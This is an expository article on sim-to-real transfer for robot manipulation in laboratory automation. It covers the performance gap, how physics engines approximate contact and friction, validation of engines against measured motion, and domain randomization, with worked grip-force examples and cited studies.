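# Sim-to-real transfer in robot manipulation and what it implies for laboratory automation

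## Laboratory robots, simulators and the gap between them

A laboratory robot is a machine that handles samples, vessels or instruments in place of a person at the bench. A robot simulator is a program that computes how the robot and the objects around it would move. Engineers train and test robots in simulators because simulated attempts cost very little and break no glassware. Robots that do well in simulation often do worse on hardware, and roboticists call carrying skills from one to the other sim-to-real transfer. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of the field by the Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory, reports that this transfer has become routine for walking robots. It remains harder for manipulation, which means moving or changing objects by physical contact. A good deal of laboratory work is manipulation, such as grasping a tube, seating it in a rack, pouring from a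 beaker or opening a vial.

### Three kinds of laboratory machine

A liquid handler is a fixed machine that pipettes set volumes between known positions. An operator lays out plates, tubes and pipette tips on its work surface, called the deck, and the machine runs a protocol that assumes this layout is correct. If the operator puts a plate in back to front, the machine will pipette into the wrong wells. In a 2025 survey cited in *A Passive AI System for Verifying Physical State on Automated Liquid Handlers* (2026), 49% of respondents said that their company's laboratories used robotics or automation. Even with automation, a technician may still load the plates, open packages, replace tips, move samples and clear faults, according to *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026).

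Robot arms can take over some of the carrying and loading. Traditionally, an engineer teaches the arm a series of positions and builds fixtures that hold each object exactly where the arm will reach for it, and the arm repeats the motion. In *Robo-MLT*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) credit such systems with consistent procedure and predictable cycle times. However, someone must write new control logic and recovery steps for every change of layout. Arms of this kind already work in self-driving laboratories, where software chooses the experiments and machines carry them out. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks build an autonomous lab* describes one in Boston for which GPT-5, an OpenAI language model since superseded, designed experiments. Each instrument sat on its own cart, and arms and rails moved sample plates between the carts. Using a language model to design the experiments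 was new, but the handling did not require a dexterous robot and was of a kind that automation engineers had long since made dependable.

A general-purpose arm has to locate objects and adapt its movement to them. The two-armed robot that Zeng and colleagues built seats a blood tube in an analyzer inlet with roughly 5 mm of clearance. The tube's position differs from run to run, so the robot aligns it using the live camera view instead of a taught position. It completed 82% of its blood gas runs and 70% of its tube-sorting runs, which is 30 and 22 percentage points above a strong existing system on the same tasks. This is a good result for a general-purpose arm, but no clinical laboratory would accept a liquid handler that failed as often.

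Simulated physics matters a great deal for general-purpose robot arms because, unlike with machines that repeat fixed movements, engineers cannot specify in advance what the arm should do in every situation. The arm has to learn from experience, and simulation is the cheapest way to provide it.

### What a simulator computes

A policy is the program, usually a learned one, that turns a robot's sensor readings into its next movement. Cameras and joint sensors supply an observation, the policy returns one or more actions, the motors carry them out, and the cycle repeats with new readings that reflect what the robot has changed. Closed-loop control uses these readings to correct a movement while it is under way, whereas open-loop control completes the movement without such corrections.

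The simulator replaces the physical half of the loop. It stores a state $s_t$, which lists the position and velocity of every body at time $t$, and advances that state in small steps, typically of a few milliseconds. At each step it takes the policy's action $a_t$ and converts it into forces at the joints. The physics engine, the part that computes how bodies move, collide and slide, then finds which surfaces are touching, works out the contact forces, and integrates the equations of motion to get the next state. Finally a renderer produces what the robot's sensors would report, $o_t$. In symbols:

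$$s_{t+1} \sim P_{\xi}(\cdot \mid s_t, a_t), \qquad o_t \sim O_{\xi}(\cdot \mid s_t)$$

The next state depends on the present state and the action, possibly with some randomness, and the observation depends on the state. The symbol $\xi$ stands for the simulation parameters, the numbers that define a simulated world. *Robot Learning from Randomized Simulations* (Muratore, Ramos and colleagues, 2021) lists masses, friction coefficients, time delays and surface appearance among them. Delays are easy to forget, but every real robot has them. Unless an engineer adds them to the simulation, commands take effect at once and sensor readings have no lag.

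Training in simulation is useful because each physical attempt takes up machine time and usually needs a person to put everything back. The Shanghai team cites one project, for the humanoid robot model GR00T N1, that generated 780,000 simulated trajectories in 11 hours. Recording the equivalent from human demonstrators would have taken about 6,500 hours. A robot can also drop simulated vials repeatedly without harming anyone. And because a simulator can restore a saved state exactly, an engineer can repeat a grasp with only the friction changed to see whether friction caused a failure. A physical bench can't be restored this exactly, for example after a liquid spills. However, the simulated result applies to real glass only after someone has checked the simulator against measurements.

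Simulation also takes labour. Höfer, Bekris and colleagues (2021) point out in *Sim2Real in Robotics and Automation* that one of the celebrated early successes, the robot hand OpenAI trained in simulation to solve a Rubik's cube, took over a year of development before its controllers transferred.

### The sim-to-real gap

Let $\pi$ be a policy and $\xi$ a simulated world. The success rate $J(\pi, \xi)$ is the share of attempts in which the policy completes its task in that world, over many attempts from varied starting positions. (Muratore and colleagues define $J$ more generally, as the expected sum of rewards over an attempt. With a reward of 1 for a completed task, 0 for anything else and no discounting of later rewards, their definition reduces to the success rate.) Write $J_{\text{real}}(\pi)$ for the same policy's success rate on hardware. The sim-to-real gap is then

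$$\Delta(\pi) = J(\pi, \xi_{\text{sim}}) - J_{\text{real}}(\pi)$$

If a policy picks up 95 of 100 simulated vials but only 60 of 100 real ones, the gap is 35 percentage points. The real success rate is written without $\xi$, the simulator's parameters, because no setting of them makes the simulator match the real bench. For example, a simulator that doesn't model how cables twist will be wrong about cables whatever its parameter values.

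Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, call the size of this difference the performance gap. They distinguish it from the reality gap, which is the mismatch between the simulated and real environments. A large reality gap does not always produce a large performance gap. A policy that jiggles a tube until it drops into place may tolerate a badly wrong friction coefficient, while one that relies on a single precise push may fail over a small error. Aljalbout and colleagues take the absolute value of the difference, but the sign is worth keeping because there is reason to expect simulated scores to be too high. Training favours whatever scores well in the simulator, including behaviour that works only because of the simulator's mistakes. A small performance gap also does not show that a policy works well, since one that drops every vial in both simulation and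 reality has a gap of zero.

Modest gaps between success rates in simulation and on the bench grow over a long procedure. Suppose each step of a ten-step protocol succeeds 99% of the time in simulation and 95% of the time on the bench, and failures are independent. The whole protocol then succeeds about 90% of the time in simulation and 60% on the bench.

Aljalbout and colleagues trace the mismatch between simulators and real robots to dynamics, perception and actuation. They group various other causes under system design, such as communication delays and safety cut-outs that exist only on the real machine.

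The dynamics gap is a difference in how the world responds to the same action. Formally, it is the average divergence between the simulated and the real distribution of next states, taken over the states and actions that the real robot meets:

$$G_{\text{dyn}} = \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)}\left[D\left(T_{\text{sim}}(\cdot \mid s,a) \,\|\, T_{\text{real}}(\cdot \mid s,a)\right)\right]$$

Here $T$ is the rule that gives the next state and $D$ is a measure of the difference between two distributions. For example, a filled vial of 50 g weighs about 0.49 newtons. Two fingers that each press on it with 0.6 newtons can hold up to $2 \times 0.6 \times \mu$ newtons by friction, where $\mu$ is the friction coefficient. If $\mu = 0.5$ in the simulator, the limit is 0.6 newtons and the vial stays put, but if the real glass is damp and $\mu$ is 0.35, the limit is 0.42 newtons and the vial slides out. Training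 in that simulator would not have favored a firmer grip, because this one already held the vial there.

Perception gaps arise when real sensor data differs from what the simulator rendered. A depth camera measures the distance to each point in its view, and most simulators compute that distance from the exact geometry of the scene. Real depth cameras lose readings on transparent and shiny surfaces, so a glass beaker may appear as a hole in the depth image. A policy trained only on clean simulated depth may then send the gripper to the wrong place or into the glass.

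The actuation gap is the difference between the movement a robot is commanded to make and the movement it makes. Simulators commonly assume that a motor's torque responds instantly and in exact proportion to the command. Real motors have dead zones, play in the gears and electrical lag, and the manufacturer's control software often filters commands in ways the user cannot inspect. An arm that moves at 20 cm per second and trails its command by 50 milliseconds is 1 cm behind its commanded position, which is enough to make a pipette tip hit the rim of a tube on a moving rack instead of entering it.

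Errors of this size do occur. In *Bridging the Sim-to-Real Gap with multipanda_ros2* (2026), the simulated and real positions of one robot arm's gripper differed by up to 1.3 cm, more than twice the clearance of the analyzer inlet that Zeng and colleagues describe. Adjusting the simulator's parameters to measurements from the real arm reduced the error in the experiment the team repeated. An arm can also correct much of such an error as it moves if it tracks its target with a camera, but not if it replays a simulated trajectory open-loop.

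Engineers can often tell the sources of the gap apart by sending the same sequence of commands to the simulated and the real robot. If the motions differ, the cause is dynamics or actuation. If the motions match but the real robot still misses the grasp, the cause is more likely perception. The two standard remedies are system identification, which estimates the simulator's parameters from measurements of the real robot and its surroundings, and domain randomization, which trains the policy in many randomly varied simulations so that it can also handle the real world.

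### Training ground and evidence

Simulation serves two purposes that are easily confused. It can train a policy that people then try on hardware, or it can evaluate a system by producing a score. People use that score to judge what the system can do, and may never test it physically. The same software can serve both purposes. LabUtopia and Labimus, two simulated laboratories mentioned in *ChemWorld* (2026), are designed to both train and evaluate robotic agents.

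The gap has different consequences depending on whether physical trials follow the simulation. In *Self-Building Labs* (2026), an AI agent developed laboratory skills in a digital twin, a simulation of one particular laboratory that is kept accurate through measurement. Calibration and modelling errors limited direct transfer to the real laboratory, and opening a drawer was one of the tasks affected. The agent therefore modelled how the drawer moved, tried other ways of handling it, and revised both the model and the actions after physical trials. The simulator's errors slowed the work, but the trials revealed them. When a simulated score is the end product, there are no such trials, and the whole of $\Delta(\pi)$ enters the conclusion undetected.

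Höfer and colleagues gave the name "Sim2Null" to simulation-only research that does not carry over to the real world, and argued that simulation results alone are not enough to validate an automation system. They still saw value in simulation-only work because it provides repeatable benchmarks and lets researchers analyse an algorithm thoroughly. They also noted that an oversimplified simulation can make a problem harder than the real one, so a low simulated score does not establish that a system would fail at the real task.

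Physical trials are slow, which makes simulation a tempting source of evidence about AI systems built on language models. *Inspect Robots* (Leet, Menon and colleagues, 2026) describes software meant to make physical testing quick. Even with it, four tabletop tasks took just under two days to set up and run with the first model, and each further model took another three to eight hours. Each model had only 20 attempts at each task, and 16 successes in 20 are compatible with a true success rate from about 58% to 92%. Physical trials can also damage hardware. Leet and colleagues cite an earlier evaluation in which a policy based on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra made several unsafe movements, damaged the equipment and eventually halted testing. Results also date quickly, since Astra outscored the older GPT-5.6 Sol by 33 percentage points on the four tabletop tasks.

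Scientific instruments pose the same difficulty. In *Evaluating Instrument-Centered AI Agents for Table-Top Science Experiments*, Cai, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested how well AI agents run physics measurements. Live instruments are hard to reset and to share at scale, so they built virtual instruments that replay data from real experiments. This let them test ten agent configurations on 37 tasks five times each, for a total of 1,850 runs. They report that the virtual instruments do not yet reproduce drift, or hysteresis, in which an instrument's response depends on its history. In *From Prompts to Protocols*, Angelopoulos, Cahoon and Alterovitz (2026) tested a language-model agent on three simulated automated laboratories, where it produced a working protocol at the first attempt 97% of the time. This figure does not show how often a robot arm could carry out the protocol.

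Demand for such scores comes largely from people who assess the risks of AI. A language model that can operate a laboratory can do different things from one that can only give advice, and *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), an issue brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, warns that agents combined with specialised tools may have abilities that do not show when either is tested alone. Some of this testing already involves laboratory machines. According to *ABC-Bench* (2026), the model cards that AI companies publish with their models refer to the benchmark's task of programming a liquid-handling robot, and the benchmark's developers also carried out a physical laboratory check for one of their tasks. Programming a liquid handler is still far from handling glassware, and in May 2026 *AIxBio Horizon Scan Spring 2026*, from the security nonprofit NTI, still described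 the gap between AI's computational abilities and physical laboratory execution as a significant constraint.

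## Why physics engines disagree about contact, friction and grasping

Physics engines compute the motion of a robot arm through empty air in much the same way, but they differ once bodies touch, as a gripper and a vial do throughout a grasp. Contact is hard to compute because forces appear and vanish abruptly. When a vial 0.1 mm above a rack comes to rest on it, the rack's upward force goes from zero to the vial's full weight. Solving the exact contact laws takes a lot of computation, so engines use simpler approximations, which vary from one engine to another.

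### The laws of contact

Le Lidec, Jallet and colleagues (2023), in *Contact Models in Robotics*, start from three laws for rigid bodies. The first is non-penetration. For two surfaces that touch, let $\lambda_n$ be the force pressing them apart and $v_n$ the speed at which they separate. Then

$$\lambda_n \ge 0, \qquad v_n \ge 0, \qquad \lambda_n v_n = 0$$

Surfaces can push on each other but cannot pull or overlap, and the contact force is zero once they separate. A condition like this, where at least one of two quantities (here the force and the gap) must be zero, is called a complementarity constraint.

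The second law is Coulomb's law of friction, $\lVert\lambda_t\rVert \le \mu\lambda_n$. The friction force $\lambda_t$ along the surface cannot exceed the pressing force $\lambda_n$ times the friction coefficient $\mu$. In three dimensions, the permitted forces fill a cone that widens as $\mu$ increases. Under the third law, maximum dissipation, friction on a sliding surface acts directly opposite to the direction of sliding.

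The friction limit in the earlier example of a damp vial follows from these laws. In general, a vial of mass $m$ between two upright fingers that each press with force $N$ stays put if

$$2\mu N \ge mg$$

An error of 0.05 in the friction coefficient can determine whether a gripper holds a vial or drops it. A 30 g vial weighs 0.294 newtons. If two fingers each press on it with $N = 0.5$ newtons and $\mu = 0.30$, friction can support 0.30 newtons, 2% more than the weight, and the vial stays in place. If $\mu = 0.25$, friction can support only 0.25 newtons, so the vial accelerates downward at about 1.5 m/s² and drops 2 cm in roughly a sixth of a second.

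The general problem is much harder. Each contact can stick, slide or separate, and the engine has to determine which while it computes the motion, because each depends on the other. Ten contacts have 59,049 possible combinations of states. Often several different sets of forces would produce the same motion, so physical laws don't determine which forces are acting.

### How engines simplify the problem

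One simplification replaces the round friction cone with a pyramid. According to *Modeling the Frictional Contact of Continuum Robots with Environments* (2026), Anitescu and Potra did this in 1997, which made the problem linear, so standard algorithms could handle it. In the four-sided version that Le Lidec and colleagues describe, friction can reach $\mu N$ along the two main axes but $\sqrt{2}\,\mu N$, or 41% more, towards a corner. When they launched a simulated cube straight along a plane, it veered to one side. The same error could stop the vial from slipping in simulation, because if a corner points straight up, the limit at $\mu = 0.25$ rises from 0.25 to 0.35 newtons.

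Another option keeps the round cone but relaxes the non-penetration law, which makes the problem convex, so it has no false minima. As a side effect, sliding surfaces push on each other across a small gap of about $\Delta t\,\mu v_t$, where $\Delta t$ is the time step, $\mu$ the friction coefficient and $v_t$ the sliding speed. With a 4-millisecond step, $\mu = 0.3$ and a speed of 10 cm per second, the gap is 0.12 mm. That hardly matters for a vial sliding across a tray, but it could for a ground-glass stopper.

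Engines can also soften contact by letting bodies overlap slightly and pushing them apart with a force that grows with the overlap, as a stiff spring would. Real materials deform, so this can be realistic if the stiffness is based on the material. Le Lidec and colleagues object that MuJoCo, an engine popular in robot learning, sets its softness to make the computation easier. If the softening also applies along the surface, true static friction disappears, and a firmly gripped vial may slowly slip.

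The time step and the number of solver iterations also introduce errors. An object that approaches at 10 cm per second can sink 0.4 mm into a surface during a 4-millisecond step. Many engines then correct the forces one contact at a time, cycling through all the contacts, and stop after a fixed number of cycles even if the forces haven't settled. When Le Lidec and colleagues simulated a 1,000 kg cube stacked on a 1 g cube, solvers of this type failed to converge.

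Grasping has a milder form of the same problem, as Abuelsamen (2026) explains in *Learning Dexterous Manipulation*. A light object is held between much heavier fingers, with many lasting contacts close to slipping. Abuelsamen describes a 2015 test in which a simulated hand held a capsule. The largest time step at which the capsule stayed in the hand differed 500-fold between engines. It was largest in MuJoCo, but MuJoCo's developers ran the test and left the other engines largely untuned.

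The table gives the usual choices of four widely used engines. PhysX is the engine inside NVIDIA's Isaac Sim.

| Engine | Overlapping bodies | Friction | Solver |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuJoCo | Soft: separates them over several steps | Can use the round cone | Convex optimization over all contacts together |
| PhysX | Hard: separates them within one step, up to a speed limit | Pyramid | Contact by contact, for a set number of iterations |
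| Bullet | Hard, with a spring-like correction for leftover overlap | Pyramid | Contact by contact, up to a maximum number of iterations |
| Drake | Soft, with stiffness as a material property | Round cone in its convex solver | Iterates until the forces converge |

Readers can no longer tell from a simulator's name which of these applies. Newton, a newer engine that runs on graphics processors, supports several solvers. One wraps MuJoCo Warp, a graphics-processor version of MuJoCo, and another, Kamino, treats contact differently. Abuelsamen notes that Isaac Lab, a training framework built on PhysX, now also offers Newton with MuJoCo Warp, so two papers that report using Isaac Lab may have used different contact physics. Researchers already use Newton for delicate contact. *ContactBench 1.0* (2026) runs its simulated tasks on Newton with the MuJoCo Warp solver and represents screw threads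 and insertion passages with detailed distance maps instead of simple shapes. *CRISP* (2026) presents an engine designed to avoid unphysical relaxations altogether.

### Engines against measured motion

*Quantifying the Reality Gap in Robotic Manipulation Tasks* (Collins, Howard and Leitner, 2018) compared a real robot arm with simulations of the same tasks in three simulators, using five physics engines and mostly default settings. Twenty-four motion-capture cameras tracked the real arm to within 1 mm. In the hardest task, the arm pushed a 7.5 cm plastic cube. The real cube slid 9.8 cm and turned by less than one degree. MuJoCo moved it 11.4 cm and one version of Bullet moved it 8.7 cm, but in both the cube tipped through 90 degrees. In PyBullet, another version of Bullet, the gripper passed over the cube without touching it. The simulations that kept the cube upright moved it less than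 1.4 cm.

Some of this came from the arm, since a gripper in slightly the wrong place will miss the cube. Still, Collins and colleagues concluded that simulating arm motion was largely solved, while simulating contact between objects was not. Settings mattered about as much as the choice of engine. Over all three tasks, the Bullet engine's position error was nearly three times as large in the simulator V-REP as in PyBullet. This may be because V-REP used a time step of 50 milliseconds and PyBullet used 10.

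Tuning an engine's contact parameters helps a good deal. In *Validating Robotics Simulators on Real-World Impacts*, Acosta, Yang and Posa (2021) fitted each engine's friction, stiffness and damping to 550 recorded tosses of a 10 cm acrylic cube onto a wooden table. After fitting, the average position error was 13.5% of the cube's width for Drake, 14.9% for Bullet and 25.1% for MuJoCo. That is fairly good for a tumbling cube, but even Drake's error, about 1.4 cm, is more than the width of many sample tubes.

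The fitted friction coefficients are more troubling. A tilt test had measured 0.18, but the best fit was 0.10 in Drake, 0.22 in MuJoCo and 0.36 in Bullet. These wrong values compensated for each engine's other simplifications. As an illustration, the vial formula gives a required grip for 30 g of 0.82 newtons per finger with the measured value, 1.47 with Drake's, 0.67 with MuJoCo's and 0.41 with Bullet's. A friction coefficient fitted in one engine therefore shouldn't be copied into another or treated as a property of the material.

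Current engines are still uneven in accuracy. Wang, Feng and colleagues (*GAUGE*, 2026) compared Isaac Sim 6.0, Newton 1.3 and Genesis 1.12 with motion capture of real objects. They entered measured physical properties and left other settings at their defaults. They divided each engine's error by the typical deviation of one real trial from the average of 20 trials, so a score of 1 means the simulation is off by no more than a real trial usually is.

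At least some engines can simulate ordinary sliding, but all three simulate impacts poorly. For a metal cube sliding down a slope, the error scores were 0.61 for Isaac Sim, 0.58 for Genesis and 1.95 for Newton. For a cube on a turntable, they were 0.17, 0.57 and 20.04. Newton was using its MuJoCo solver, and softened friction is one plausible cause of its large error. For a bouncing rubber ball, the best score was 15.6.

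A small fault in contact handling can also change how a benchmark scores a robot. Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy*, found simulated episodes in which a policy correctly put a can into a basket, but the can then shot out at up to 22 metres per second. PhysX had reported an overlap of about 2 cm between the can and the thin basket wall, although they were not touching, and removed it in a single step.

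Zhou and colleagues then placed the can at 300 poses in the basket with no robot present. The can flew out in 91% of them in PhysX and 5% in MuJoCo. The gap was partly due to settings. MuJoCo's figure rose to 42% when they made it remove overlaps faster, and PhysX's fell to zero when they capped its separation speed at 0.1 metres per second.

The false contact came from a numerical threshold in PhysX 5.3.1 that a later version had already reduced. With the smaller threshold, one policy succeeded in 98 of 100 attempts at five container tasks, up from 89. The engine had made the policy look worse than it was, although simulated scores are often too high. Thin-walled containers are common in laboratories, and the fault affected more than baskets. In another benchmark running on PhysX, Zhou and colleagues recorded a tube leaving a contact at 4.3 metres per second.

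### What agreement between engines shows

If two engines predict different outcomes for the same scene, at least one is wrong. This gives a rough measure of uncertainty. Let $J_A$ and $J_B$ be the success rates of one policy in engines A and B, and $J_{\text{real}}$ its success rate on hardware. Then

$$\max\left(|J_A - J_{\text{real}}|,\ |J_B - J_{\text{real}}|\right) \ge \tfrac{1}{2}|J_A - J_B|$$

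If one engine gives a success rate of 90% and the other gives 50%, at least one of them is off by 20 percentage points or more, even without a robot test to show which. But this comparison gives only a minimum error, so if both engines give 90%, the real rate could still be very different.

Agreement between physics engines does not confirm that they are right, because their errors are not independent. Wang and colleagues tested engines on Newton's cradle, a row of hanging metal balls in which one ball strikes the row and the ball at the far end swings out. Isaac Sim reproduced only 20% of the real momentum transfer and the Newton engine only 26%, although the two use different contact models. A likely reason is that both advanced in steps of 5.6 milliseconds, far longer than a collision between metal balls lasts.

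Acosta and colleagues also found cases where two engines made similar errors. Drake treats contact as soft and Bullet treats it as hard, yet their errors on the tossed cube were nearly equal, and both gave it too little bounce. In a separate test of a two-legged robot landing from a jump, Drake and MuJoCo both made the robot twist more than it really did on some landings. Acosta and colleagues suggest that this is because both engines placed the contact forces at single points, which can't resist twisting, while a real foot touches the ground over an area. For the same reason, two engines with point contacts could both predict that a vial held between padded fingertips will swivel when in fact it won't.

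Engines can also share a wrong input. If an engineer enters $\mu = 0.30$ for glass that has $\mu = 0.25$, every engine that solves the laws accurately will predict that the grasp on the 30 g vial holds. Agreement is some evidence when the engines differ in a way that could affect the result. If a grasp succeeds with both a pyramidal and a round friction cone, the cone's shape probably doesn't decide the outcome. Running Newton's MuJoCo solver alongside MuJoCo adds little evidence because the two share a contact model.

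### When feedback makes contact errors harmless

Robots trained in imperfect physics engines still work on hardware because, as Aljalbout and colleagues point out, a robust policy can tolerate a simulator's errors. Feedback is one source of that robustness.

Le Lidec and colleagues compared contact models by simulating a four-legged robot whose controller replanned continually from the robot's current state. The choice of model hardly changed the robot's walking speed on flat ground with good grip ($\mu = 0.9$), but the speeds soon diverged on bumpy, slippery ground ($\mu = 0.3$). These results show when the choice of model matters, but not whether any of the models matched a real robot, because they compared the simulations only with one another.

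*ComFree-Sim* (2026) describes an engine that computes contact forces with a direct formula instead of an iterative solver, and simulates scenes with many contacts two to three times faster than MuJoCo Warp. In trials with a real robot hand turning objects, a controller that used the simulator to plan its movements succeeded more often when the simulation ran with less delay, which suggests that speed can matter more than further accuracy for a controller that replans constantly.

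Feedback helps if the robot can sense the error, has time to act, and can still undo the damage. Aligning a tube above a rack under a camera meets all three conditions. Holding a vial can meet them only with fast sensing. The slipping vial took a sixth of a second to fall 2 cm, so a controller that updates five times a second, like the one in Collins and colleagues' experiment, may get no reading in that time. A controller that reads a touch sensor 100 times a second gets about 16 readings.

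A simple safety margin in grip force can also be enough. Fingers that squeeze with 1 newton each will hold the 30 g vial at any friction coefficient above 0.15, and a sturdy vial can withstand that force. A thin plastic tube or a loosely capped container may not tolerate the extra force.

Feedback helps much less with impacts, with objects the robot has already released, and with tight fits where a part jams before the sensors detect a problem. The policies that Zhou and colleagues tested were receiving camera images when the can flew out of the basket, but the gripper had already released it.

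## Randomizing the simulator and calibrating it to a real robot

Even a simulator with accurate contact equations needs accurate values for its parameters, $\xi$, such as the mass of each arm link, the friction between the fingertips and a damp vial, and the delay before a command reaches the motors. Nobody knows these values exactly. Engineers can estimate them from measurements of the real robot, which is called system identification, or train over a range of values, which is called domain randomization. The best-known projects have used both.

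### Training in many simulated worlds

Ordinary training looks for the policy with the highest success rate $J(\pi, \xi)$ at one setting of $\xi$. Domain randomization looks for the policy with the highest average over a distribution $p(\xi)$:

$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim p(\xi)}\left[J(\pi, \xi)\right]$$

The training program usually draws a new $\xi$ at the start of each attempt and keeps it until the attempt ends. Muratore and colleagues note that this common practice lacks a rigorous justification, but redrawing $\xi$ at every time step also causes problems. If stacked cubes changed size mid-attempt, they would overlap or hang in the air.

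Visual randomization varies the camera's images by changing colours, lighting and camera position. Dynamics randomization varies masses, friction, motor strength and delays. For example, holding the 30 g vial from the earlier example requires a grip of at least $mg/2\mu$ from each finger. If training varies the friction coefficient $\mu$ between 0.2 and 0.4, a grip of 0.74 newtons holds the vial in every simulation. It will also hold the real vial if the real $\mu$ is anywhere in that range, so nobody has to measure it.

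A policy's average success rate across simulated worlds can hide failures under specific conditions. For example, a policy might succeed in 95% of the worlds but drop the vial in the other 5%, where the glass is damp. Despite its high average, it would be useless on a real bench where the glass is damp.

The score also tends to be too high, for a reason that Muratore, Gienger and Peters (2019), in *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning*, set out mathematically. Training can only sample a finite number $n$ of worlds. If $\hat{J}_n(\pi)$ is the average success rate over those worlds, then

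$$\mathbb{E}\left[\max_{\pi} \hat{J}_n(\pi)\right] \ \ge\ \max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\xi}\left[J(\pi, \xi)\right]$$

To see why, suppose two policies both succeed 50% of the time over all possible worlds. In the sampled worlds, one might score 55% and the other 45% by chance. Training keeps the one that scored 55%, which falls back to 50% in new worlds. The expected overestimate shrinks as the number of sampled worlds $n$ grows. This argument assumes that the real world is a draw from $p(\xi)$, and more samples don't help if it lies outside that distribution.

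### From locating blocks to turning a Rubik's cube

Randomizing the simulator predates deep learning. According to a review by Muratore and colleagues, Jakobi and colleagues added random noise to a simulated robot's sensors and motors in 1995, arguably achieving the first sim-to-real transfer in robotics. Recent methods differ mainly by changing the simulator's parameters directly.

In *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*, Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017) trained a network to find an object on a table from a single camera image, using only simulated images with random and deliberately unrealistic colours and patterns. They also varied the lights and the camera position and added up to ten other objects as distractions. On 480 real photographs of eight simple shapes, the average error was about 1.5 cm, compared with 0.3 to 0.5 cm in simulation. Accuracy dropped sharply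 with fewer than 1,000 different textures, and training without distracting objects raised the error in cluttered real scenes from 1.8 to 7.2 cm.

A robot using two of the most accurate detectors picked up its target in 38 of 40 trials, and it succeeded in 9 of 10 trials with a detector for a food can. Only the vision was trained in simulation, and standard motion-planning software moved the arm. An error of 1.5 cm is acceptable when a gripper closes around a block, but it would put a pipette tip outside the mouth of most sample tubes.

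Peng, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2017) next randomized the physics of movement in *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Control with Dynamics Randomization*. They trained a simulated arm to push a puck to a target while varying 95 parameters, including the mass of every link in the arm, the puck's friction and the time between actions. They report that the policy performed about as well on the real arm as in simulation, with no further training.

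In *Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation*, Andrychowicz, Baker and colleagues at OpenAI (2018) took on a much harder task. They trained a five-fingered robot hand to turn a block to one requested orientation after another without dropping it. A turn counted if the block came within 0.4 radians (about 23 degrees) of the target. Each attempt ended after 50 turns, a drop or a long stall. In simulation, the team multiplied surface friction by a random factor from 0.7 to 1.3 and masses by one from 0.5 to 1.5. They also added effects that the physics engine did not model, such as delayed commands, slack in the tendons, lost tracking markers and small random pushes on the block.

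The policy reached a median of 50 turns in simulation and 13 over ten trials on the real hand, where individual trials ranged from 1 to 50. If every turn were equally likely to fail, these medians would correspond to a success rate per turn of at least 98.6% in simulation and about 95% on the hand.

A policy trained without randomization hardly transferred, completing a median of 0 turns on the hand. The median was 2 when the team randomized everything except the physics parameters, and also 2 when they left out only the added effects. The team alternated these trials on the same robot, so wear can't explain the difference. The skill was also fairly specific to the block. After further training on an eight-sided prism, the medians were 30 turns in simulation and 5 on the hand, and the hand never made more than a few turns in a row with a ball. Andrychowicz and colleagues suggest this may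 be because they had not varied any parameters for rolling.

Choosing the ranges by hand had taken months. Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2019), in *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*, automated the choice with a procedure called automatic domain randomization:

1. Start with a single simulated world, set to calibrated values. Each parameter's lower and upper limits are equal.
2. Pick one parameter and set it to one of its limits. Draw the others from their current ranges and measure how well the policy does.
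3. After enough such tests at that limit, average the results. If the policy does well, move the limit outward by a fixed step, and if it does badly, move it inward.
4. Keep training the policy on worlds drawn from the current ranges, and repeat.

By the end, simulated gravity ranged from 6 to 14 m/s² and the width of the Rubik's cube from 4.9 to 6.6 cm. The table shows the number of consecutive turns, out of a possible 50, for the block task. Each row is based on ten trials on the robot.

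| Policy | Mean in simulation | Mean on the robot | Median on the robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 policy, as first tested | 43.4 | 18.8 | 13 |
| The same policy, retested in 2019 | 33.8 | 4.0 | 2 |
| Ranges set by hand, trained in 2019 | 42.5 | 2.7 | 1 |
| Automatic ranges, same training time | 40.5 | 13.3 | 11.5 |
| Automatic ranges, longest training | 46.7 | 32.0 | 42 |

Of the two policies with equal training time, the one with hand-set ranges scored slightly higher in simulation but did about a fifth as well on the robot, so anyone choosing by simulated score would have picked the wrong one. A laboratory that repairs or upgrades a robot also can't assume that its policies will still work. In the retest, the 2018 policy was the same, but the hand had changed, and its fingertips had more rubber, among other differences.

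For the Rubik's cube, existing software computed the moves and the hand carried them out. The team had the hand scramble a solved cube, which is as hard as solving one and easier to set up. The full sequence took 43 successful moves (26 face turns and 17 flips of the whole cube). The best policy got at least halfway in 6 of 10 trials and finished in 2, which is compatible with a true completion rate of about 6% to 51%. With manually set randomization ranges, the hand never got halfway.

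These results also relied on a cube with built-in sensors that reported the angle of each face. When cameras had to estimate the angles, the hand got halfway in 2 of 10 trials and never finished. Training used about 13,000 years of simulated experience. *DeXtreme* (2022), a project on turning objects in a robot hand, allowed any target orientation, whereas the earlier work required a flat face to point upward. It also ran the hand in an open laboratory instead of a cage.

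Vision again depended heavily on randomization. Akkaya and colleagues trained one network to locate the cube without randomization and another with it. Their position errors were similar on simulated images, at 3 mm and 2.6 mm, but on real images the error was 69 mm without randomization and 6.5 mm with it.

### What wide ranges cost

Wide randomization ranges make training slower. Andrychowicz and colleagues needed about 3 years of simulated experience to learn block turning without randomization and about 100 years to reach the same performance with everything randomized. Training time on their computers rose from 1.5 hours to 50.

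More computing can't help when a parameter's range is so wide that no single behaviour suits all of it. Suppose an engineer, to be safe, widens the friction range for a 30 g plastic tube to between 0.05 and 0.4, but keeps the force at which the simulated tube buckles fixed at 2 newtons. At the lowest friction, each finger has to press with 2.9 newtons, which would buckle the tube. A policy with one fixed grip does best on average by squeezing at just under 2 newtons. This holds the tube in about 93% of the simulated worlds, but leaves almost no margin for error in the buckling force. If the real tube has $\mu = 0.3$, it needs only 0.49 newtons, and if it buckles at 1.8 newtons instead of 2, the robot will crush it every time.

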